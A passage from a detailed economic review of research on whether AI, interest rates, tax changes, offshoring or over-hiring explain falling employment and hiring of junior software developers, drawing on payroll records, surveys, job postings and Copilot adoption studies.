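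A tax rule like that singles out developers, so it could produce the pattern Crane and Soto found. In the studies they cite, Cowx, Lester and Nessa found that companies cut research spending in response, while Du and Li, with more firms and more years of data, found no cut in firms' own research. The coder slowdown is also nearly as large, at 3.0 points, in industries with few coders, where the rule should have mattered less. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in July 2025, so if the tax rule was the main cause, coder employment should recover as firms adjust.

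Offshoring is the explanation with the least data and the one Crane and Soto's method is worst at ruling out. The career guide Vault lists overseas outsourcing, alongside AI, among the causes of the decline in programmers. In Crane and Soto's numbers, a company that moves ten coding jobs from Ohio to another country and keeps its American sales staff looks exactly like one that replaced ten coders with agents. In one of their historical examples, data entry clerks show a large loss specific to their occupation from the 1990s on, and Crane and Soto think offshoring may be part of the reason.

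When Crane and Soto drop computer systems design, the industry of software and IT contractors, the slowdown grows to 4.3 points a year. They write that about 40% of coders work in this industry, although a table in the same paper gives 33%, and BLS puts 29% of software developers there. One might expect offshoring to show up most in this industry, so contractors losing work to foreign rivals can't be the main cause of the slowdown. Banks or manufacturers might still be moving their in-house coding abroad, but these data wouldn't show it.

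Hiring by AI companies has the opposite effect, but a small one. Crane and Soto estimate that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together employ fewer than 15,000 people. Even six times that number, to allow for start-ups and AI groups at other companies, is less than 2% of the number of American coders.

AI is a reasonable explanation for part of the coders' slowdown, and over-hiring explains much of the slowdown in their industries. There is too little evidence to say how much of the remaining few percentage points a year is due to each of AI, interest rates, taxes and offshoring.

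### Why the totals can't show who holds the jobs

BLS projects 106,100 openings a year for developers and testers between 2025 and 2035. Only about 18,500 of them come from growth, and the other 87,600 come from people moving to a different occupation or stopping work. Over ten years, those departures would total 876,000, or 46% of the number of jobs in 2025. Some of the people leaving will have joined during the decade, so fewer than 46% of the developers and testers employed in 2025 would leave.

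Departures include developers who retire at 65, become managers, or give up after a year of failed applications. As with the team of 100, the total would be the same no matter who filled the vacancies.

The household survey interviews the same people for four months, stops for eight and then interviews them for another four, so it can compare someone's occupation over a little more than a year. But the sample is too small for much detail. A sample of 50,000 workers would include about 140 programmers and 680 developers. If the developers divided evenly into junior, mid-level and senior, each group would have about 230 people, and chance alone could easily move its size by 13% in either direction. A slowdown of 3 points a year would be too small to distinguish from that random variation.

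The survey also does not collect job grades. Product managers are even harder to find in the data because the BLS does not list them as a separate occupation.

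## Payroll records by age

The monthly household survey reaches only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25 at a time, too few to show whether firms have stopped hiring beginners. Payroll companies record the age, job title and pay of far more workers, and researchers can analyse the data within a couple of months. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. The Stanford researchers first circulated the paper in August 2025, and their August 2026 revision has data up to June 2026.

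### The ADP sample and the exposure groups

ADP runs the payroll for firms that employ more than 26 million Americans. The main sample covers full-time workers under 70 at firms with records in every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which leaves 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. A second, smaller sample goes back to January 2018, before the pandemic. Using a fixed set of firms stops the totals from jumping when a company changes payroll provider, but it leaves out every firm founded since the sample began, along with any graduates those firms hired.

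The researchers sort occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using the ratings that Eloundou and colleagues published. The groups have equal numbers of occupations but different numbers of workers. In November 2022, the least exposed group had 6.4% of the sample's workers and the most exposed group had 38.3%, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates the figures every month. The most exposed group includes software developers and programmers, along with accountants, customer service representatives, receptionists and chief executives.

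About 30% of the records lack a job title. The researchers fill each gap with the worker's previous known title or, if there is none, the next one. With this method, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth fell by 12% between November 2022 and June 2026. With the gaps left empty, it fell by 8%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the pattern across exposure groups is the same either way. But using a later title can add people to 2022 and not to June 2026, the last month in the data, so it may exaggerate declines. This probably happens in every exposure group, so comparisons between groups are more reliable than the change in any one group.

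### How the 19% is calculated

Suppose that in November 2022 there were 100 young workers in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and another 100 in the other three fifths. By June 2026 the exposed group had fallen to 89 and the other had grown to 110. If the exposed group had kept pace, it would also have 110 workers, so it is 21 workers, or 19%, short.

The 19% is not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. About half of the gap comes from growth in the comparison group. The measure also counts some people twice, because a graduate who takes a warehouse job instead of an office job makes one group smaller and the other larger. If both groups started at 100 and five people made that switch, with nothing else changing, the groups would stand at 95 and 105. The gap would be almost 10%, even though just as many young people had work.

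For every 100 young workers at the start, 57 were in the exposed group and 43 were not. The exposed group shrank to about 51 and the other group grew to about 47, so young employment as a whole fell by 2%. Employment at ages 35 to 40 grew by 11%.

Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample, but young people's share of those jobs shrank.

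Earlier versions of the paper gave a gap of 13% and then 16%, after adjusting for conditions at each firm. The current figure of 19% has no such adjustment, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones. By the current measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and has grown by four points in a year.

### Software developers by age

The online appendix charts software developers separately, with a line for each of six age bands, but doesn't give the values. Using data up to September 2025, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reported in slides for a January conference that employment among developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen 20% since late 2022. In October 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab described the same series as showing large declines at ages 22 to 25, modest declines in the next-youngest groups and growth among older developers.

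Customer service representatives show a similar pattern, but less exposed jobs do not. Stock clerks' employment has little relation to age, and among home health aides, employment grew most for the youngest workers. Young people in some exposed occupations therefore face a problem beyond the general difficulty of finding a first job.

Pay shows little sign of the same trouble. After ChatGPT's release, real base pay grew somewhat faster for developers aged 22 to 25 than for older developers, though the gap has narrowed recently. If firms mainly stopped hiring the lowest-paid beginners, the average would rise without anyone getting a raise. Across the exposed occupations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that differences in pay growth are small compared with the gap in employment. But their pay data exclude bonuses and shares, which can be a large part of software engineers' compensation.

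### Hiring and separations

Brynjolfsson and colleagues count a hire when a worker appears at a firm where they weren't the month before, and a separation when a worker disappears from one. They add up each over a year and divide by the group's headcount a year earlier.

Since 2022, hiring and separation rates have both fallen at every age and every level of exposure. Among young workers, separations fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones, the opposite of what one would expect if firms were dismissing young staff to replace them with AI. Hiring rates for the two groups diverged after 2022.

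This is the paper's most important finding on whether the work changes or the workers do. It implies that most of the harm fell on people trying to enter the field, who were not hired, while those already employed mostly kept their jobs. Relative to the normal rate for each occupation, a 24-year-old developer employed in 2022 was, on this evidence, no more likely to leave afterwards than a 24-year-old warehouse worker.

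A drop of less than a tenth in the hiring rate, sustained for three and a half years, would be enough to produce the headline decline in employment at ages 22 to 25. The band covers four years of age, so about a quarter of its members turn 26 each year. If another 15% leave their firms each year, firms have to hire 40 people for every 100 in the band to keep its size constant. If they hire 37 instead, the band shrinks by 3% a year, or about 10% between November 2022 and June 2026.

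Because of the same ageing, the 89 young workers of June 2026 are almost entirely different people from the 100 of November 2022. Forty-three months passed between the two dates, so only those who had turned 22 in the five months before November 2022, about one in ten, were still under 26 at the end. The others have moved into the next age band or left the sample, and the published totals don't follow them. Researchers have used other records, such as Denmark's national registers, to follow individual workers as AI arrived.

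The hiring finding calls for caution because firms hire partly to replace people who leave, so when fewer people quit, there are fewer openings. William Rodgers and Alice Kassens, writing for the St. Louis Fed, describe a "low-hire, low-fire" labour market that is hard on young people regardless of AI. It could be hardest on those in exposed occupations, who more often need a degree and so start work later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the same divergence appears in jobs that don't require a degree and among 18-to-21-year-olds.

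The measure of separations also combines resignations and dismissals, so it can fall while dismissals rise. If resignations dropped from 20 to 12 per 100 workers and dismissals rose from 5 to 8, separations would fall from 25 to 20. The paper cites a study of California unemployment claims that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed college-educated workers.

The national survey gives some support to the hiring explanation. The Dallas Fed used the Current Population Survey to study young workers in exposed occupations. *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, a summary of the research, attributes their lower employment mainly to fewer people moving straight from outside the workforce into a job, as students do when they start work right after graduating. Layoffs and unemployed people's difficulty finding work played little part.

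### Automating and complementary use

The exposure ratings don't distinguish AI that does a task from AI that helps a person do it. To separate the two, Brynjolfsson and colleagues use Anthropic's index of what people ask Claude to do. The index counts a conversation as automating if the user hands over a whole task, such as formatting a document, or keeps pasting in error messages for Claude to fix. It counts a conversation as complementary if the user works through several drafts with Claude, asks it to explain something or has it check finished work.

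The researchers then estimate how employment growth in each occupation varies with the automating share, the complementary share and the total amount of use together. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was 9.8 percentage points lower in occupations whose automating share was one standard deviation higher. The gap was 3.6 points at ages 26 to 30 and a statistically insignificant 1.7 points at 31 to 34. Complementary use had no clear relation to young workers' employment, but at ages 41 to 49 it was associated with growth 2.4 points higher. More recent usage data give similar results.

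Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this their most direct evidence on how AI might be affecting jobs. It is what one would expect if junior staff mostly do tasks that a manager could also give to an AI. But the index scores whole occupations, so a junior developer and a principal engineer get the same score, and the data can't show that firms use AI to replace one and help the other. Occupations with the lowest complementary shares also hardly use Claude, so comparing them with the rest partly compares jobs that use AI with jobs that don't.

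For the revision, the researchers also had a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, rate ADP's 7,514 job titles on how much they rely on codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and manuals, and on tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, and older workers' employment grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. The result for codified knowledge is no longer statistically significant once the researchers account for how many workers in each occupation have degrees.

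### Ages 26 to 34 as a guide to mid-level workers

The paper doesn't report results by job grade, so this section uses age as a proxy. Someone who starts as a developer at 22 could be mid-level by their late twenties and senior by their early thirties. The 26–30 and 31–34 age bands are therefore the paper's closest match to mid-level workers.

The table below gives average employment growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations minus average growth in the least exposed fifth, between November 2022 and June 2026, in percentage points with standard errors in brackets. The figures differ slightly from the 19% calculation, which compares the top two fifths with the other three.

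| Age | Firms in the data since 2021 | Firms in the data since 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −19.3 (3.3) | −17.9 (3.6) |
| 26–30 | −7.4 (2.8) | −4.8 (3.3) |
| 31–34 | −3.0 (2.8) | −1.4 (3.0) |
| 35–40 | −3.2 (2.6) | +0.1 (3.1) |
| 41–49 | +1.7 (2.4) | +3.1 (3.2) |

The gap at ages 26 to 30 is between a quarter and two fifths as large as at 22 to 25. In the 2021 sample, the plausible range is about −13 to −2 points, so there was probably some decline relative to less exposed jobs. In the 2018 sample, the range is −11 to +2, which includes zero. Neither sample shows a clear gap at ages 31 to 34. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab likewise describes "muted evidence" of similar patterns up to age 34.

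If AI is the cause, the order of the exposure groups is a little odd. For ages 26 to 30, the second most exposed fifth did worse than the most exposed, at −8.7 and −6.4 points in the two samples. It also did worse at ages 31 to 34.

These numbers cover all exposed occupations, not just software. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations, the gap for 22-to-25-year-olds barely changes, from −19.3 to −19.0. Only the developer series gives figures for software by age, and its declines in the next-youngest groups were modest.

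Age bands could also hide a large change in mid-level jobs. Suppose half of the developers aged 26 to 30 are mid-level and half are senior. If mid-level jobs fell by 10% and senior jobs grew by 5%, employment in that age band would fall by only 2.5%.

The earlier cut in junior hiring may also explain some of the weakness in the 26-to-30 band, even if no firm has reduced its demand for mid-level staff. A 24-year-old whom nobody hired in 2023 is missing from that band in 2026. On this evidence, mid-level workers in exposed jobs have lost much less ground than beginners, but the paper can't establish how mid-level engineers in particular have fared.

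### The decline before ChatGPT

The most serious objection is that exposed jobs had begun to deteriorate before ChatGPT came out, according to Frank and colleagues, whom the paper cites. In their critique, *Looking for the Ladder*, the Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet also question how well the timing fits AI as the cause.

The 2018 sample shows the same thing. During the pandemic, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, peaking around mid-2020. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the first 13 points of the decline only reversed the pandemic boom, returning the gap to its 2018–2019 level by November 2022. That reversal would not explain the further 17-point decline.

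This is good evidence against the idea that the labour market was simply returning to normal, but less convincing evidence that ChatGPT changed anything. The relative decline was about 5.4 points a year between mid-2020 and November 2022 and about 4.7 points a year afterwards, so it did not speed up. Something other than AI must have driven the earlier decline, and it may have continued after November 2022.

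Comparing workers within the same firm rules out causes that affect the whole firm equally. If a company freezes all hiring because money is short, exposed and less exposed jobs there suffer equally, so the freeze doesn't affect the comparison. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report in their February note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, that with this adjustment the decline becomes significant only in 2024. They accept that other causes probably explain at least part of the earlier decline, and write that several factors lie behind the fall in young developers' employment.

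The within-firm estimate has also weakened. In the original paper, young employment in the most exposed fifth had fallen by about 11% relative to the least exposed fifth in the same firms. Under the same rules, the new data, with better matching of job titles and the gaps filled in, show a fall of about 5%, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). The estimate for the second most exposed fifth held up, at about 12%, but developers are in the most exposed fifth, so the evidence about software jobs is weaker. With looser rules about which firms to include, the most exposed fifth shows a statistically significant fall of about 7%.

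### Education, interest rates and remote work

Brynjolfsson and colleagues re-estimate the gap for 22-to-25-year-olds while accounting for other ways in which exposed occupations differ from the rest.

| Accounting for | Firms in the data since 2021 | Firms in the data since 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −19.3 | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.4 | −17.8 |
| Whether the job can be done remotely | −17.1 | −17.3 |
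| Remote work in job advertisements | −18.5 | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −5.9 | −9.1 |
| Interest rates, remote-work advertisements and degrees | −5.1 | −8.0 |

Controlling for education removes between half and two thirds of the gap, and no other control makes much difference. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, so comparing the most and least exposed jobs largely means comparing graduate jobs with others. If the pandemic damaged recent graduates' education, or if firms now need fewer graduates, exposed occupations would do worse even if AI had no effect.

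The researchers reply that education may be what exposes workers to harm from AI, since AI is best at the codified knowledge that colleges teach. Controlling for education would then remove part of AI's effect as well. They treat the estimates with and without this control as the two ends of a range, which seems fair, though the range is wide.

Education makes the results for software especially hard to interpret. Among occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, as in software, employment of young workers fell overall and exposure made little difference. Young developers may therefore be facing the same troubles as young graduates in general. But in occupations where fewer than 30% have degrees, the most exposed jobs shrank while the least exposed grew, a difference visible up to age 30. Poor schooling during the pandemic can't easily explain that.

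The case against interest rates as the explanation is stronger for the economy as a whole than for software. Exposed occupations are on average less sensitive to interest rates than unexposed ones such as construction, and accounting for sensitivity hardly changes the result. But the measure of sensitivity comes from the years before 2020, mainly reflects industries that produce goods, and isn't specific to young workers. It could easily miss the effect on a software company that hired beginners with cheap investor money in 2021 and couldn't raise more in 2023.

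The gap is still −16.6 points when technology firms are left out, so a slump in technology didn't create the pattern across the economy. But this check also leaves open whether the fall among young developers came from AI or from the over-hiring, interest rates and tax changes that might explain the slowdown Crane and Soto measured.

Using data from online professional profiles and job postings, Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent effect of AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to ADP's records, the link with AI got stronger. They attribute the disagreement to the data, and nobody has yet shown which source is more accurate.

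### Comparison with national surveys

The firms in the ADP sample are larger than average, and their total employment grew by 6.3% over the period, compared with 3.1% nationally. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore check their result against the American Community Survey, a large yearly survey of households. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was −2.2 points in the survey, and could have been zero, compared with −13.2 points in the ADP data.

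Most of the disagreement comes from education, health care and public administration. In professional services, information and finance, the sectors that include software companies, the two sources nearly match, at −23.1 points in ADP and −21.3 in the survey. The survey estimate is imprecise, ranging from −35 to −7. The Census Bureau also changed how it weights the survey in 2024, which accounts for some of the difference.

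For software workers, the close match between the payroll records and the household survey in white-collar sectors matters more than the overall mismatch. The match makes it less likely that young developers just moved from ADP's clients to small firms outside the sample, because the survey would include them there. This support is limited, though, because the survey figure covers every exposed occupation in those sectors and stops in 2024.

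### Government records of hiring

*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, uses government records that link workers to their employers. The records don't list occupations, so Tucker measures exposure by industry and state. This method counts a receptionist at a software company as exposed and groups a developer at a hospital with the hospital's other staff. The study covers workers aged 22 to 24.

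In the most exposed fifth of these industry and state combinations, employment of young workers fell by a statistically adjusted 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it stayed stable in less exposed industries. The decline came mainly from reduced hiring, as in the ADP data. The association between exposure and falling employment held across most sectors of the economy.

Tucker also finds that the hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025 because employment had shrunk. A group of 100 workers that hires 40 people a year has a hiring rate of 40%. If the group shrinks to 88, it needs only about 35 hires a year to keep the same rate. Young people looking for a first job therefore still face fewer openings than before, even though the rate looks normal.

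Tucker estimates that monetary policy could explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in young workers' employment, but finds no evidence that it explains the sudden drop in hiring. Remote work and rising education levels remain possible explanations, and some of the trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic.

The timing of Tucker's result is the hardest part to reconcile with the payroll evidence. Tucker finds that hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, but the ADP estimates that compare workers in the same firm show a clear decline only from 2024. Few firms can have reorganised their work around a chatbot within a few months of its release. An immediate drop would make more sense if employers stopped recruiting because of what they expected AI to do, or if something else hit the same industries at the same time.

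## Job postings and firms that adopted coding AI

If employers stopped recruiting beginners because of what they expected AI to do, the change should appear first in their job postings, which a firm can rewrite in a day. Postings also state how much experience an employer wants, which payroll records don't. But postings rarely show whether the employer uses AI, so other researchers have identified firms that adopted it and tracked their hiring.

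### Fewer advertisements for junior developers

Westby and colleagues compared US software developer vacancies in the 12 months before and after ChatGPT's release, using data from Lightcast, which collects job advertisements from more than 50,000 online sources. They counted an advertisement as junior if it asked for three years of experience or less and as senior if it asked for four or more, which put many mid-level jobs in the senior group.

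Junior vacancies fell by 14–15% relative to senior ones, but demand for both was dropping sharply, so the relative decline doesn't mean that employers swapped juniors for seniors. Advertisements in the sample fell from about 45,000 in October 2022 to 19,000 a year later. Senior advertisements fell by more than half, and junior ones fell further. The sample excludes any combination of city and job title with fewer than five advertisements.

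Westby and colleagues checked whether junior technical jobs were doing badly in general. Relative to senior vacancies, junior vacancies fell 11–13% more for developers than for other computer occupations. Mechanical engineers showed no clear change. These checks make a general slump in junior technical hiring an unlikely explanation, but a slump specific to software, such as one following the pandemic hiring boom, could still be responsible.

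The timing also makes ChatGPT's role less clear. The monthly estimates turn negative almost immediately after its release, but in their breakdown by industry, Westby and colleagues write that junior vacancies began shrinking relative to senior ones in mid-2022, before the release. ChatGPT can't have started that decline, though it may have made it worse.

### From three years of experience to four

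Between the third quarters of 2022 and 2023, the average experience that employers asked of developers rose from 5.30 to 5.64 years. Nearly all of the increase came from employers asking for more experience under the same titles, rather than advertising more senior ones. Westby and colleagues found that the average rose by about 0.35 years when they kept the 2022 mix of titles and updated only the experience requirements. When they updated only the mix, it moved by about 0.01 years.

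The 14% figure does not necessarily mean that jobs disappeared. Suppose employers advertise 100 developer jobs, 30 asking for three years' experience and 70 asking for more. If they raise the requirement to four years for three of the 30, junior vacancies fall to 27, senior vacancies rise to 73, and the ratio of junior to senior falls by 14%. The number of jobs is unchanged, and the average requirement has risen by only 0.03 years. Changes like this could account for much of the real fall in junior vacancies. Graduates with no experience are shut out whether employers cut junior jobs or raise their requirements, but only cutting jobs reduces headcount.

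Some junior jobs may also have dropped out of the count because employers stopped stating how many years of experience they required, and the main analysis excludes advertisements without a figure. In the year to October 2023, the share of advertisements asking for three years or less fell from 20.2% to 14.5%, while the share giving no figure rose from 30.2% to 34.6%. The share asking for four or more rose slightly, from 49.6% to 50.9%. Westby and colleagues got similar results when they predicted the missing figures from the rest of the advertisement, which is some reassurance that the exclusion did not distort their findings.

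Firms also raise their requirements when workers are plentiful and relax them when workers are scarce, according to earlier research that Westby and colleagues cite, some of it by Modestino. Software employers in 2023 had less than half as many vacancies as a year earlier, so they could be selective regardless of AI.

Between October 2022 and October 2024, even junior advertisements asking for AI or machine-learning skills fell by 46%, from 1,915 to 1,029. Senior advertisements asking for these skills fell by 9%, from 4,338 to 3,934. The paper gives the junior fall as 86.1% because it mistakenly divides by the later number.

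The junior advertisements that remained put more weight on problem solving, communication and attention to detail, though the evidence for this is thinner. Westby and colleagues drew a straight line through each skill's figures for the year before ChatGPT, extended it to November 2023 and compared this forecast with the actual figure. The forecast for interpersonal communication was 0%, so the large apparent gain, to an actual figure of 21%, is mostly the result of a bad forecast. Problem solving was at 16.7% against a forecast of 13.1%, a much smaller but more believable gain.

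### Using contract dates to isolate the effect of Copilot

Raymond and Dillon used GitHub's sales records to identify which firms had bought Copilot. They matched these records to employment histories that the data company Revelio Labs compiles, largely from LinkedIn profiles. Their sample covers 5,414 large companies in the Americas and Europe from January 2021 to June 2025. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

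Comparing firms that bought Copilot with firms that never did would have been misleading. Firms that went on to buy it were larger and more technical, and their hiring had surged in 2021 and slumped in 2022. After ChatGPT's release, their technical hiring fell by about 10% relative to firms that never bought Copilot, but their technical headcount rose by about 7%. The first number could be used to argue that AI destroys jobs and the second that it creates them, but both result from the earlier hiring boom.

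Contract review dates offer a way to separate GitHub Copilot's effect on hiring from firms' existing hiring plans. A large firm can't adopt new software until its legal, security and purchasing staff have approved it, and getting them together is difficult. Every firm in the sample already stored its code with GitHub and had a regular contract review with the company, where those staff met anyway. The firms' next review dates were fixed before Copilot went on sale to businesses in January 2023, so a firm whose review fell in February had an easier route to Copilot than one whose review fell in October, for reasons unrelated to its hiring plans. Early and late firms looked alike before the launch, except that the early ones were larger.

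A year after its review, a firm was about 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than a firm still waiting, and its monthly technical hiring was 7.6% lower. Since most firms' decisions didn't depend on the review, that 7.6% averages a few firms that responded with many that didn't. To estimate the effect on the firms that responded, Raymond and Dillon divide the change in hiring by the change in adoption. In the quarterly data, in logarithms, this gives

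−0.073 ÷ 0.215 = −0.340

which is a fall in hiring of about 29%.

The 29% estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from a 61% fall to a 9% rise. The 7.6% estimate is more precise, with an interval from under 1% to about 14%. The division also assumes that contract reviews affected hiring only through Copilot. Two checks support this assumption. Reviews before the launch had no effect on technical hiring, and firms didn't hire fewer accountants after the later reviews, whereas a general hiring freeze would have reduced accountant hiring too.

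Separations showed no clear change. The data rule out an increase of more than about 12%, so mass dismissals are very unlikely, though a modest rise is possible. Total technical headcount didn't clearly change either. The average firm had 823 technical workers and hired about 18 a month. Cutting that hiring by 7.6% means about 16 fewer hires over a year, or 2% of the technical staff, so a firm can hire noticeably fewer applicants for a year with little change in its size.

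Copilot also accounted for only part of the 29% fall in the sample's technical hiring between 2022 and 2024. Raymond and Dillon attribute 10% of the fall to Copilot if they apply the smaller estimate to all firms, and 51% if they assume that every buyer reacted as strongly as the firms that bought it because of the reviews.

### Which engineers the firms stopped hiring

Raymond and Dillon had a language model read pre-Copilot job descriptions on LinkedIn and score how much of each job was coding. Software engineers scored highest, at 47%, and design engineers, who mostly work on hardware and products, scored 5%. Hiring fell for juniors in code-heavy roles, but it didn't fall faster for juniors overall or for code-heavy roles overall. Among firms that the reviews prompted to adopt Copilot, hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40%, while junior hiring in less code-heavy roles,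 such as systems and infrastructure engineering, showed no decline.

This pattern is good evidence that coding tools were responsible, since pressure on all junior staff would have affected both groups. It also fits the idea of weak and strong bundles, as a junior who mainly turns tickets into code is easier to do without than one who also keeps servers running. The size of the fall is uncertain, though, as the interval for the 40% fall runs from a 72% fall to a 1% rise.

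The number of experienced software engineers hired did not detectably change, but the interval runs from a 56% fall to a 64% rise, which is too wide to conclude that their jobs were safe. Firms became more selective about them. New hires had about 1.3 more years since their first degree and were 4.7 percentage points more likely to hold a master's or doctorate. External recruitment of experienced engineers fell by 13% while moves within the firm held steady, which favored existing employees over outside applicants.

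Junior hires had no more experience than before, which appears to conflict with Westby and colleagues' claim that employers raised the bar for entry-level work. Employers may ask for more in advertisements than they require when hiring. Alternatively, Revelio may classify jobs as experienced once they require more experience, which would remove them from the junior group. About half of the records also lack a graduation date, so neither result on experience is very reliable.

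The "junior" software engineers in the data were on average 4.8 years past their first degree, compared with 8.7 for the experienced group. Many firms would call someone mid-level nearly five years after graduating. The 40% fall was therefore not limited to new graduates, and it probably also affected some mid-level engineers looking for a new employer.

This evidence covers Copilot up to mid-2025, when it mostly completed lines of code and answered questions. An agent that can build a whole feature might also affect more senior engineers.

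### Firms that advertised for AI specialists

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, cover far more firms but have to infer which ones adopted AI. They use résumés of about 65 million US workers at more than 280,000 firms from 2015 to 2025. They count a firm as an adopter if it advertised for a "GenAI integrator", someone who would build generative AI into its operations.

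Junior employment fell sharply at the adopting firms. AI World, summarizing the research, reports that senior employment there kept growing and that workers with mid-tier educational backgrounds suffered most. The economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2025) quotes Hosseini and Lichtinger's finding that the decline came mainly from slower hiring, as it did at the firms that bought Copilot.

Raymond and Dillon's comparison of buyers with non-buyers gives reason for caution about this design. Companies recruiting AI integrators in 2023 probably had money and large technical ambitions, and such companies had just been through the steepest boom and slump. Comparing juniors with seniors inside the same firm doesn't help if the firm hired too many juniors in 2021 and was now correcting that. The method also misses companies that bought an AI tool without advertising for anyone to install it.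 They end up in the comparison group, which would make the measured effect too small.

Hosseini and Lichtinger also study workers of all kinds, so their result is about junior office staff as much as junior developers. Their study is useful here mostly as corroboration, because they reach the same conclusion about hiring from different data, and its weaknesses differ from those of the contract-review study.

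### Inferring exposure to agents from share prices

*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) covers the spread of coding agents since late 2025, which neither adoption study does, but its measure is more indirect. It uses data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hundreds of AI models and handles roughly 2% of the world's AI traffic. The paper counts a reply as agent use if it ends with the model calling an outside tool, for example to run code or change a file. This gives a weekly growth rate for agent use in general.

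They then look at whether each company's shares do better in the weeks when agent use grows quickly. For each listed company they estimate

r = α + β·F + γ·m + ε

over 26 weeks, where r is the weekly return on the company's shares, F is the growth of agent use and m is the return on the whole stock market (both returns are measured above the interest on safe assets). Suppose the market is flat for a month. Agent use jumps in two of the weeks and stalls in the other two, and a retailer's shares rise in the first pair and fall in the second. The retailer then has a positive β. The researchers treat β as the company's exposure, on the theory that investors collectively know something about which firms agents will change.

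Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, an upgrade to its coding agent, on 29 September 2025. Borri and colleagues fixed each company's exposure just before the release and counted its job postings on Lightcast afterwards. Over the next six months, growth in postings was 4.73% lower for each standard deviation of extra exposure (interval about 1.6% to 7.8%). Controlling for general AI exposure reduces this to 4.15%, or about 82 fewer postings out of 2,006 for an average company in the sample. In the months before the release, exposure had no clear relation to postings.

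The fall was limited to less senior jobs. Postings asking for up to five years of experience grew 4.87% more slowly, while those asking for six or more showed no significant change.

β measures something relevant to the use of agents, but not very precisely. More exposed companies were somewhat more likely to mention AI agents in their financial reports over the following six months, by 1.4 percentage points on an average of 5.5%. But a regression on 26 weeks of share prices also picks up whatever else moved those shares at the time. The window before the Claude Code release, for example, includes the market turmoil over US tariffs in April 2025.

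The results by industry and occupation are harder to attribute to coding automation. The relation was strongest in health care and small and insignificant in high technology and telecoms, where one would expect a coding agent to matter first. Postings for production and transport jobs, which involve little coding, slowed by 2.8%, slightly more than the 2.3% for managerial, business and scientific jobs. Perhaps investors favoured companies that were about to cut costs of every kind, partly by using agents. The 4.73% is therefore weak evidence about software jobs in particular, even though the study took its date from a coding tool.

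### What a posting count and an adoption study each measure

ChatGPT became available to every employer in the same week, so Westby and colleagues had no comparison group without access to it. Their estimate therefore combines everything that hurt junior developers relative to senior ones that year, including real savings from AI, the end of the hiring boom, and decisions by managers who had no AI tools but expected to need fewer graduates soon.

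Raymond and Dillon isolate the effect of one tool, Copilot, so they miss some of AI's wider effects. If every firm, with or without Copilot, had cut junior hiring by 10% because its managers had read about AI, their comparison would not show the cut. Their study also does not capture how adoption at one firm affects employment at others. Juniors whom a bank turned down may have found jobs at smaller companies, so total employment may have fallen by less than the estimates suggest. Or the adopting firms may have taken customers from rivals, which then hired fewer people too.

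The studies also put an engineer with five years of experience in different groups.

| Study | What it measures | Software only? | An engineer with five years' experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westby and colleagues | Advertisements before and after ChatGPT | Yes | Senior |
| Raymond and Dillon | Hires and separations after a contract review | Technical staff | Often junior |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Employment at firms seeking AI integrators | No | Depends on the grade inferred from the résumé |
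| Borri and colleagues | Advertisements after Claude Code 2.0 | No | In the less experienced group |

Part of the confusion about mid-level engineers comes from how studies classify their jobs. Westby and colleagues, who found that senior vacancies held up better, counted many mid-level jobs as senior, while Raymond and Dillon, who found that junior hiring fell, counted many as junior.

### Why listings can rise while hiring falls

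*Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (Tech Times UK, 2026) cites Indeed figures, reported by CNBC in October, showing that US software development listings had risen almost 15% since late February 2025, while listings for all jobs had fallen 7%. Software listings were still about 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level and would have to grow by another 38% to recover fully.

Senior roles accounted for 71% of the growth in listings between May 2025 and May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title for 37%, with some overlap. This fits the payroll records, in which employment has grown among older developers and fallen among the youngest. It also doesn't contradict the studies of 2023 and 2024, because total listings can recover from a slump that mostly affected juniors even if junior listings don't.

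Job listings can rise while hiring falls, because the number open on a given day depends on both how many jobs employers post and how long each listing stays up. If employers post 100 jobs a month and each stays open for a month, 100 are open at any time. If they post only 95 but take 21% longer to fill them, about 115 are open, so listings have risen by 15% while hiring has fallen by 5%. Employers who want rare combinations of skills, such as long experience plus a record of working with agents, could well take longer to find someone.

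Job postings have also become quicker to write. A manager who was unsure about hiring another engineer might once have put off writing the description, but a language model can now draft it in a minute. Suppose a firm used to advertise 100 jobs and fill 60. It now advertises 120, but it makes only five hires from the 20 extra, speculative postings, and a tighter budget means it fills only 50 of the other 100. Postings have risen by 20% and hires have fallen by 8%. Firms also fill some advertised jobs with existing employees, which adds no one to the payroll.

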